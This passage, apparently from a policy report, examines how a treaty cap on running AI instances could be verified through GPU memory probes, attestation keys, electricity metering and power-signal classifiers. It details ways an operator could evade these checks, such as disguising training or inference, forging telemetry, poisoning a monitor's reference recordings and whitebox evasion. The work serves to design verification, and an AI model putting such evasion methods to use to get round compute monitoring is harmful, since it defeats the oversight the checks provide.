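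Monfared and colleagues ran this test 550 times on an H100 with a 60 GB block of data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in ordinary memory, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. They then ran language models on the same chip. The largest, with 72 billion weights, didn't fit beside the block, so part of the block spilled into ordinary memory and the test's answers became visibly slower. The test had almost no effect on the chip's power use or the speed of the models running on it, because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes.

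Their other three probes use hash puzzles, long chains of calculations that the GPU has to do in order, and large matrix multiplications. Running a language model on the same chip slowed its answers to these probes, and larger models generally slowed them more. However, the probes ran continuously and used considerably more power.

None of the probes counts instances, but the memory test could limit how many more a server can hold. The eight-chip server from the earlier example has 1,128 GB of memory. If the prover declares 500 GB of weights and 100 instances with 5 GB of cache each, 128 GB is left over. The verifier could in principle fill that space with random data to keep the prover from adding about 25 more instances of the same size. The prover could still make room by compressing the caches or moving those of waiting agents to ordinary memory.

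Two weaknesses would matter to an inspectorate. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the probes give false alarms or miss a violation, and they left the choice of thresholds to later work. Their method for identifying hardware recognises only the type of GPU, so another GPU of the same type could answer. They accept this, but in a count of instances it would let an idle chip answer in place of a busy one. Testing every chip at once would make this substitution much harder.

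A finer fingerprint might also help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes timing memory reads from each of the small processors inside a GPU to produce a table of delays for that device. This would solve the problem only if two GPUs of the same type had reliably different tables and an owner couldn't fake a table.

### Extracted keys

A prover who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false reports about what that chip is doing. If every chip has its own key, the prover must extract one for each chip they want to lie about. NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300. At that rate, hiding 10,000 agents this way would require the keys of about 174 fully loaded chips.

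Monfared and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated low-cost physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025, and that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it covers. A signature from a machine that the prover can open unobserved is therefore weak evidence on its own.

One response is to make tampering visible. A tamper-evident seal shows an inspector that someone has broken it, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Attackers can apparently defeat some older seals, they acknowledge, but they think it would be hard to do this unnoticed to a large fraction of the chips in a data centre.

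An instance cap may not give the verifier that advantage. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 174 would be less than 0.2% of the total. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the 174, and they would need to examine about 1,700 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise the tampering when they saw it.

Stronger enclosures detect an intrusion and erase the key before the attacker can read it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for such protection, and no public report of anyone breaking them. They still think a state could probably get into the best enclosures available, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security processors that engineers designed this protection for, because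 some give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for tools.

### Trusting the company that made the chip

The chip's manufacturer could cheat as well as its owner. NVIDIA's certificate is at the root of the chain that Gu and colleagues traced, and NVIDIA also signs the firmware and supplies the approved measurements. NVIDIA, or a government able to compel it, could sign firmware that under-reports the count or certify a fake chip. The verifier's checks would still succeed because the signatures would be genuine.

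A Chinese inspector would therefore have good reason to doubt a count signed by American chips in an American data centre, as would an American inspector relying on Chinese chips. The owner might distrust the chip too, since a mechanism that reports on the chip's use could also leak secrets or contain a hidden off switch. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a built-in way for the government to access encrypted voice messages. Privacy objections and technical flaws kept it from being widely adopted.

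Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This is more practical for a small, simple processor than for a whole accelerator, because an accelerator's maker would be reluctant to publish the design and its complexity gives an attacker more places to hide a circuit. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem.

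Another option, suggested by Petrie and Aarne, is to divide trust among three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept whatever two of them agree on. If one came from each side and one from a third country, neither side could falsify the count alone. Updates could likewise require signatures from several states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, until such hardware exists, states could share and review the designs of existing security systems, take some components apart to check them, and rely on the checked systems alongside inspections and intelligence.

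Chips that predate these features will remain in use. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the generation that includes the H100, so older chips would need added hardware to be part of the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without governance features grows with every year of delay. A treaty could count each known chip without these features as full, as with rented chips that have no matching tenant, to encourage owners to retrofit or retire it.

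## Checking declarations against electricity use

An electricity meter works on chips of any age, including those without attestation features. Every operation uses energy, and the verifier can clamp a meter onto the machine's power cable, so the reading never passes through hardware or software that the prover controls. If every operation used the same amount of energy, the verifier could subtract the energy of the declared work from the reading and attribute the rest to hidden work.

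But the number of operations per joule varies widely, and the prover controls most of the factors that determine it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, to calculate how much work a prover could hide by exploiting this variation. If the verifier has only a meter and a check on the declared number format, the prover may be able to hide more work than the chip could do in that format at full speed.

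### How two workloads leave the same reading

Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power draw as follows:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it is calculating, for example through leakage current and cooling. The energy per operation depends on four things:

| Factor | Why it matters | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
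|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Data values | Circuits use energy when bits flip, so multiplying zeros is cheap | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Fetching numbers from more distant memory activates more circuits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate) |

Clock speed isn't in the table because a faster clock raises power and operations per second in the same proportion. Clock speed still matters indirectly, since faster clocks need higher voltages.

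To measure the first three factors, Kimpson and colleagues had the A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. The data ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns, which flips every bit each time the chip loads the next number. The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much.

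Even within one format, the energy used per operation varies enough to confuse a verifier. In fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Suppose a chip has an overhead of 80 watts. If it does 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each, it draws 280 watts. If it does 200 trillion per second at 1.1 picojoules each, it draws 300 watts. Slightly lower overhead or speed in the second case would make the two power readings equal, even though one workload is almost twice the size of the other.

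### Deriving the largest hidden computation

Kimpson and colleagues use β (beta) for the largest hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format. If β is 0.5, the prover may have hidden up to half a machine's worth of work. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. For example, an A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, an 8-bit format.

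The derivation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran. The verifier would have to confirm the second assumption separately, for instance by re-running samples of that work.

Two limits then apply to the hidden work. The first comes from energy. A verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could explain, so it must allow for declared work at its most expensive and overhead at its highest. A prover who does the declared work cheaply and keeps the overhead low can spend the difference on hidden work:

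Energy limit = (range of cost per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

The other limit comes from spare capacity, since hidden work needs time on the chip:

Capacity limit = (1 − utilisation) × capacity × (peak speed in hidden format ÷ peak speed in declared format)

Utilisation here counts only the declared work. β is the smaller of the two limits divided by the capacity. As utilisation rises, the declared work can mask more hidden work but leaves less of the chip free to run it, so the prover can hide the most at the utilisation where the two limits are equal.

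### What the A100 measurements gave

Besides the electricity used by declared work, the formulas require two more measurements. The first is the overhead. To measure it, Kimpson and colleagues recorded the chip's power in five idle states, including before any program had started using it and immediately after heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a meter error of 5% in either direction makes the range 41.2 watts wide.

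To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers ran the same burst of fp16 work at the start of each 10-second window, added a varying number of int8 multiplications as the hidden work, and left the chip idle for the remainder. Energy use rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per hidden operation. The bound uses 0.51 picojoules, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the window's total energy by its total operations would have given a higher figure, but it would have included overhead energy that a prover's chip uses whenever it is on, with or without hidden work.

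These numbers show how the worst case arises. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of an A100's capacity for one second:

1. The declared work is about 131 trillion operations. At 2.19 picojoules each, it could use 287 joules, but the prover does it for 144 by using cheap data. That frees 143 joules.
2. Low overhead frees another 41 joules, for a total of 184.
3. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 joules pay for about 361 trillion hidden operations.
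4. The chip has 58% of the second left. At the int8 peak, that is enough time for about 362 trillion operations.

The two limits agree, and 361 trillion is 1.16 times the chip's fp16 capacity of 312 trillion, so the worst-case β is 1.16.

This figure is deliberately generous to the prover. It assumes the declared work and the hidden work that use the least electricity, along with the lowest overhead, though nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve all three. It also uses published peak speeds. With the speeds reached in the experiments, β would be 0.91.

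Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much work they could hide in practice. An honest run did a fixed number of fp16 multiplications on data that takes more energy to multiply, then idled until 10 seconds had passed. A cheating run did the same number on data that takes less energy and filled the remaining time with int8 work, sized so that the total energy would match. They counted the cheating run as undetected if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

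With declared work at 10% of the chip's capacity, the cheating prover hid work equal to another 19%. With declared work at 21.6%, it hid 41%, the largest amount that passed the test. The formula allows 72% at that utilisation, so the true limit for this chip lies between 41% and 72%. In both runs, the hidden work was almost twice the declared work.

### What further checks can exclude

A verifier with more information can lower β. Kimpson and colleagues work through a cumulative series of checks and assumptions.

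Re-running the declared work lowers β from 1.16 to 0.34. The verifier measures how much energy the work takes on its own hardware, with the original data, so the prover can no longer pass off data that takes little energy to process as data that takes more. The two sides' hardware may still differ in energy use, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same type. Chips from different makers might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to about 0.54.

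This check works only if the verifier knows the clock speed and memory use of the prover's chip. Otherwise the prover can run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did and use the saved energy for hidden work, and β stays at about 1. No tool for observing the clock is ready to deploy. The chip could report its own clock speed, which would require trustworthy attestation, or the data centre could lock its clocks. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions.

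The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on what hidden work would be worth doing. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, compressed its weights to int8, and ran it on data from real text. They tested two versions with different proportions of int8 multiplication and fp16 attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. These versions used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, so the same energy could support at most about a fifth as much hidden work. This result requires the prover's hidden work to take at least as much energy per operation as these layers, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation does.

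The last step lowers β to 0.059 by narrowing the range of possible overhead. A chip that works throughout the period cannot be in the cold, unused state that gave the lowest idle reading. Excluding that state cuts the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would lower β further, to 0.030.

All these figures come from one chip model, the A100. The platform did not let Kimpson and colleagues control the clock, so they never varied the voltage, and a prover who could vary it might hide more. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An external meter has its own errors and also measures other equipment's electricity use, which would raise β.

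### From hidden operations to hidden instances

The paper also lowers β by assuming that the hidden work runs in fp16. β is then 0.66 without re-running the declared work and 0.23 with it. The paper's reasoning is that anyone stealing computing power to train a frontier model would very probably need fp16 or a similar format, because training such a model from scratch in int8 isn't a practical way to reach the same abilities.

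This doesn't carry over to a cap on instances, because a finished model can run in int8 or lower precision. Kimi K2.6, for example, stores each weight in half a byte. The relevant figures for hidden inference are therefore still 1.16 and 0.34. They could be higher on a chip with faster low-precision formats. If the hidden format ran at four times the speed of the declared one and nothing else changed, the formula would give 1.56. But if the declared inference also ran in int8, the hidden work would have no speed advantage.

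The transformer layers are the paper's closest match to hidden inference because they come from a real language model in a format that operators use. The paper's figure of 0.071 also depends on re-running the declared work at a known clock speed, which verifiers can't yet do. Applying the formula with the transformer layers' energy use but without the re-run gives about 0.40.

Even a small β can hide many instances, because it is a share of the chip's full capacity and inference often uses little of that capacity. Suppose a prover's declared instances use 10% of it, which is within the range that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. The formula then gives these limits:

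| What the verifier has or assumes | Worst-case β | Hidden work per unit of declared work, at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and declared format | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| Cost of transformer layers, without a re-run | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Re-run and cost of transformer layers | 0.071 | 0.54 |
| The same, with a warm chip | 0.059 | 0.42 |
| The same, with overhead measured directly | 0.030 | 0.13 |

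A prover who declares 10,000 instances could therefore hide about 4,200 more even under the assumptions that give 0.059, if all the instances run the same model at the same speed. Hidden instances of a smaller model would need fewer operations per token, so the same energy could support more of them.

Most of the remaining uncertainty at 10% utilisation comes from the overhead. In the row for a warm chip, the overhead accounts for about 95% of the hidden work. For inference, a verifier may therefore gain more from measuring the idle power of the prover's machines than from refining its estimate of the energy each operation uses.

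The table is only a rough guide because the A100 experiments used matrix multiplications that reuse each number many times, so the memory arrangement changed their electricity use by only 4%. Decoding has to reread weights from memory for every token, and Kimpson and colleagues expect memory use to matter much more for such work.

The energy used per token also depends on the batch size, which the prover chooses. The weights are read once for all the contexts in a batch, so each token usually takes less energy in a larger batch. The saving can be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, because different contexts may need different weights. Each added context still needs its own arithmetic and cache, so the meter would show some increase. But a prover who declared a small batch and ran a large one could generate the hidden tokens with less energy per token than the verifier expected. The verifier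 would need evidence of the true batch size, such as the rounding errors that Cankaya found in exact re-runs.

During training, chips often repeat calculations instead of fetching stored results, so an operation count based on energy overstates the useful work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inference normally has no such repeats, which makes energy-based accounting easier to apply. This advantage is smaller for agents, because an operator may discard a waiting agent's cache and recompute it later. Speculative decoding also uses energy on guesses that the main model rejects. A prover could overstate this wasted work to account for the energy that hidden instances use.

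A reading can also be too low. If a prover pads its declaration with work that never ran, the meter may show less energy than even the most efficient way of running the declared work would need. This would expose a large exaggeration, though a prover could use up the difference by running hidden instances.

### From one chip to a data centre

The verifier has to decide where to put the meters in a data centre with thousands of chips. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site, but they also measure cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. The verifier must estimate the power these use and subtract it, which adds error. Meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server leave out the building's cooling but still include the server's other parts. Measuring each AI chip separately gives the smallest error but, according to *Verifying International Agreements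 on AI*, may require redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

At a large site, a small error in estimating electricity use could hide thousands of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At a site that draws 100 megawatts, an error of 1% is 1 megawatt, enough to power 500 chips. If these were GB300s, they could run about 29,000 agents at the 57.5 agents per chip in NVIDIA's test. Misjudging cooling alone could cause an error of this size. If cooling used 20 megawatts and the verifier's estimate of it was off by 5%, the verifier's figure for the power going to the computers would be off by 1 megawatt.

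Averaging a meter's readings over time reduces random noise but not a constant error, such as always reading 1% low. The parties would therefore have to agree on how to calibrate the meters, as well as how often to read them.

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their bound to a whole data centre, because the prover can choose how to spread the declared work over the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example. Suppose one server draws the same power doing 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and another draws the same power doing 200 units of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It has done twice the declared amount of each task, and both power readings still match the declaration.

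The suggested remedy is to accept only explanations in which the servers run reasonably efficiently. A claim that the first server ran task A and the second ran task B would fail this test, because swapping the tasks would have doubled the output. For inference, the rule would also have to let honest operators trade some efficiency for speed, as they do when they use small batches.

Realistic meters are also coarser than the laboratory equipment used in many tests. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect the meters to sit where power enters a rack or a site, behind equipment that smooths the signal. Their method uses the shape of that signal over time to recognise training, whereas β depends only on total energy.

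Even an accurate meter measures only the power that passes through it, so inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also seal the meters and put cameras around them. Because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, they could compare the readings with the heat the site gives off and the size of its cooling system. To keep the prover's data from leaking, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their devices.

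Electricity company bills are becoming a less complete record, because more data centres are planning to generate their own power. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that delays in connecting to the grid in the United States and Europe have led developers to plan gas-fired plants on site. Many of these plants are meant to be temporary, but BloombergNEF expects that keeping them running may be profitable even after the grid connection is ready. The verifier would have to meter the generators as well as the grid connection, or place its meters further inside the site, where all the power passes on its way to the racks.

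### What governments require data centres to report

Governments have begun collecting data on data centres' electricity use, mainly to plan power grids. If the data were detailed enough, a verifier could compare them with a prover's declarations without installing any meters.

The United States has not completed a national survey of data centres' energy use. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, started three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. In its announcement, EIA (2026) listed 196 companies operating data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one of its data centres there. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling. A verifier would need this information to separate the computers' electricity use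 from the rest of the building's. But EIA (2026) confirmed in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had called for a mandatory annual survey, that answering was voluntary.

On 27 November 2026, the agency proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026. It would publish only combined figures, under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. The proposal doesn't state whether answering would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

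The survey would count a separate building, or a clearly defined part of one, as a data centre, along with its cooling and backup power equipment. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that a campus would also have to file if its buildings shared power and cooling. That would make the annual figure for a large campus a poor guide to any one building.

Two other American measures would add to the data. According to 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires the agency to include computing sites in its existing Form 861. Federal energy regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to report to a register of large loads any customer using 50 megawatts or more.

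| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| US pilot studies | Started in March 2026; voluntary | At least one site per company in three regions |
| US Form EIA-872 | Proposed; not stated whether mandatory | One report a year from sites of 1 megawatt or more; published only as combined figures |
| US Form 861 | Congress has passed a bill to add computing sites | Not yet settled |
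| US register of large loads | Approved by regulators | Utilities list customers of 50 megawatts or more |
| European disclosure rules | Mandatory since 2024 | Comparable to the planned American disclosures |

The last row relies on a technology news page, devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. It describes the United States as about two years behind Europe and reports that the head of the American agency told two senators that the pilots would lead to mandatory reporting.

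An annual total of electricity use would be far too coarse to check a cap on the number of instances running at once. A site that averages 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If it drew another 10 megawatts for one week, it could run nearly 290,000 hidden agents, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip and 57.5 agents per chip, but the year's total would rise by only 0.2%. The site could also keep the total unchanged by using less power in another week.

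Many instances could also run at sites below the size thresholds. On the same assumptions, a site just below 1 megawatt could run about 29,000 agents without having to answer the proposed survey, and one just below 50 megawatts could run about 1.4 million without appearing in the register of large loads.

The reports would still help a verifier find large errors. If a site reported using 17.5 gigawatt-hours in a year, its average draw was about 2 megawatts, enough for 1,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. An operator who had declared only 400 chips there would have to explain the difference. But the verifier would need that site's report, and the American proposal would make only combined figures public.

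A treaty could require operators to give the verifier their own reports and hourly electricity readings for each building. Utilities could supply matching figures for grid power, which would make it harder for a prover to change the numbers alone. But even perfect hourly readings would be subject to the limits that Kimpson and colleagues found on a single chip, so they could not replace evidence about the work itself. Hourly totals also omit the rapid changes in power within each hour, which carry information about the kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses those changes to check whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared.

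## Recognising workloads from electrical signals

Two jobs can use the same energy in an hour but draw it in different patterns. A verifier who records a chip's power many times a second may therefore be able to tell whether the chip is training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated to AI. This matters for a cap on instances because a prover could claim that chips are doing training or scientific computing and run instances on them instead. 1,000 falsely declared GB300 chips could run 57,500 agents at the rate in NVIDIA's test.

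Most of the research is about the opposite kind of cheating, in which a prover secretly trains a model on chips it declared were running inference.

### Why training and inference look different

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The optimiser update then changes the weights. The update mostly moves data through memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large cluster, all the chips also stop together about once a second to exchange results.

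Inference has no backward pass or weight update. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a chip draws 80% to 90% of its rated maximum power during prefill and 40% to 60% during decoding. Requests arrive at irregular times, so on a busy server prefill for some requests overlaps with decoding for others, and the power draw doesn't follow a regular cycle.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

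One approach is to train software to tell workloads apart using many recordings of each kind. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 to sense changes in current. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second. The recordings covered 17 open models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and idling.

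The classifier first separates recordings of AI work from other recordings, then separates training from inference. It uses 30 measurements, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, but not the overall size of the current. It was right 97% of the time on models it was not trained on. Accuracy was still about 95% after Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a much cheaper probe might be enough.

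They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. One disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Disguise | Detected by the original classifier | Detected after it learned the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update split into small pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
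| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An extra rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update raised the last detection rate to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training without a probe, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report. These include power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, each sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work from a GPU model it had not been trained on.

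Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. They ended with 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every disguise it had learned, but new ones could still get past it. In the hardest tests, where the evader knew how the previous classifier worked, detection of disguises new to the retrained classifier fell to between 43% and 87%.

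Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it should be the normal assumption, because rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector. This is right for a treaty, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

The prover's own software also reports these readings and could forge them, so the method depends on tamper-resistant telemetry. An outside meter can catch some disguises that the chip's readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure the power drawn by a whole desktop computer. Ordinary AI and scientific work drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported, while several disguises drew 180 to 230 watts more because they kept the CPU busy.

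### A check fitted to declared work

A verifier can also check whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared, without trying to identify any other work. Kimpson tested this approach, called a signature check, on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared activities were decoding, prefill and idling, and all the AI work used one small model with 168 million weights.

The check needs two sets of recordings of declared work. Software learns from the first set, then scores each new five-second window by how much it differs from those recordings. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows in the second set exceed. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

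On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although it had been developed without any examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Nearly all of the declared time was idle, and only about half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server remains uncertain.

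The check can fail in two ways if the reference recordings are incomplete. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor alarmed 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. When idling was missing only from the set used for the fit, the idle windows in the second set scored so high that they raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

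An operator could cause the same silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero.

Inspectors can test a monitor by having the chip run training openly and checking that the alarm goes off. This would expose the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of open training windows. It would not expose the monitor with 18 added windows, which still flagged over 99% of them while missing the hidden run. A useful test therefore has to resemble the work a prover might hide. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of decoding on other days.

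| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must record | Training, inference and other work, preferably with disguises | Every kind of declared work |
| What an alarm means | The chip appears to be training | The chip appears to be doing undeclared work |
| Where it fails | New disguises, and honest work unlike its examples | Incomplete or corrupt recordings |

In Kimpson's tests, a classifier trained on examples from the same chip did nearly as well as the signature check and also found all 188 episodes. Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did worse. The version trained on their disguises labelled all of Kimpson's declared prefill as training. The version trained without the disguises mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill, but completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the chip.

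The signature check suits a cap on instances better, because it can flag any undeclared work, including inference on a chip declared as training. Its main drawback is that it needs reference recordings. A company with many models and constantly changing traffic would need far more of them than Kimpson made, and nobody has measured how quickly that number grows.

### One meter for a whole data centre

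Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job at a site with 100,000 of them. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect a large training run. They used simulated power readings because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

Their method looks for the cycle of computing and communication, which repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second in their model. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency often misses it. The software instead divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

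Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid most of the five-minute windows. The most effective version hid 73% of them, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, a model trained with that version needed 93% more computation to learn as much. The tests did not include batteries or other energy storage, which could smooth the power draw that the meter measures.

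For checking a cap on instances, the most useful result might be the absence of the regular power cycle of training. If a prover declared that most of a site was training one large model and the meter showed no such cycle, inspectors would have reason to ask what the chips were doing. However, Kimpson and colleagues modelled inference as noise with no characteristic rhythm, and they did not check that part of the simulation against measurements.

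### Inference that looks like training

All the disguises in these studies were meant to hide training, but a prover under an instance cap would want to make inference look like training.

Disguising inference as training may be easier than disguising training as inference. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an evader can't remove the backward pass and still train the model. But a prover running inference can add pointless work to raise its power use, which would slow the instances down without stopping them.

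In one of Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, inference requests arrived in regular bursts, about once a second. All three classifiers they tried labelled every one of these recordings as training. The researchers regarded this mainly as a source of false alarms, since someone hiding a training run has no reason to imitate one. However, someone hiding how many instances they are running does have a reason to make inference look like training.

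Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, including different batch sizes. In 35% of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Decoding stayed outside that range because the chip has to keep rereading the KV cache. This is encouraging for a verifier, since an instance that is writing text spends much of its time decoding. But the test covered only this one ratio and didn't include deliberate attempts to imitate training.

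Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prompt processing, with no decoding, so their 97% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise instances that are generating text.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, comes closest to what a verifier would need. It describes a check fitted only to power patterns from training Llama models. The check classed Qwen training as similar to those patterns and inference as less similar. A verifier could use such a check on chips declared to be training models, although the experiment used a single GPU.

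Some declared training would also include a lot of real inference, because the model generates rollouts, or practice attempts at tasks. A power trace might show decoding, but it could not distinguish rollouts from agents doing a company's ordinary work. If the treaty counts both as instances, the verifier needs to know how many there are but doesn't need to know what they are for.

### From a power trace to a number of contexts

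Finding inference on a chip declared for training would expose a false declaration, but it would not reveal how many instances were running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that broad totals for training and inference are too weak to rule out covert development or deployment, and that verifiers need evidence of individual workloads.

None of the four studies tried to detect extra inference hidden among declared inference. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each model's inference at the same batch size as its training. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their tests. Kimpson did not test a server with varied load, and the simulation of a whole data centre did not include the number of contexts as a variable.

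Engineers who plan power supplies have produced more relevant measurements. Wilkins and colleagues recorded the power draw of an H100 running a small model that received a request about every four seconds. Power rose when a request arrived and fell when one finished, so the power draw closely followed the number of active requests. A verifier might be able to use power draw to count the contexts on a chip this lightly loaded.

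Busy chips are harder. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured servers handling from 1 to 256 requests at once. Power rose with the number of requests only until the chip reached its power limit. After that, more requests meant longer waits, not more power. Their model of this relationship has the form:

Power = idle power + power range × *S*(load)

*S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The load depends on the logarithms of the number of requests, the size of the model and the length of the text. When Wang and colleagues knew all three, their predictions of average power had a median error of about 3%.

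Counting requires the reverse calculation, which is much less precise near the top of the curve. Suppose a chip idles at 100 watts, has a range of 500 watts above idle, and has a load that rises by 0.35 whenever the number of requests doubles. Halfway up the curve, doubling the requests adds about 43 watts, well above a 3% error of about 11 watts. At 95% of the range, doubling them adds only about 7 watts, which is less than a 3% error of about 17 watts, so the verifier could miss half the contexts.

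Even on a chip below its limit, one power reading could come from many combinations of model size, text length and number of requests, because increasing any of them would move the chip along the same curve. The verifier would need independent evidence of the model and context lengths to estimate the number of contexts.

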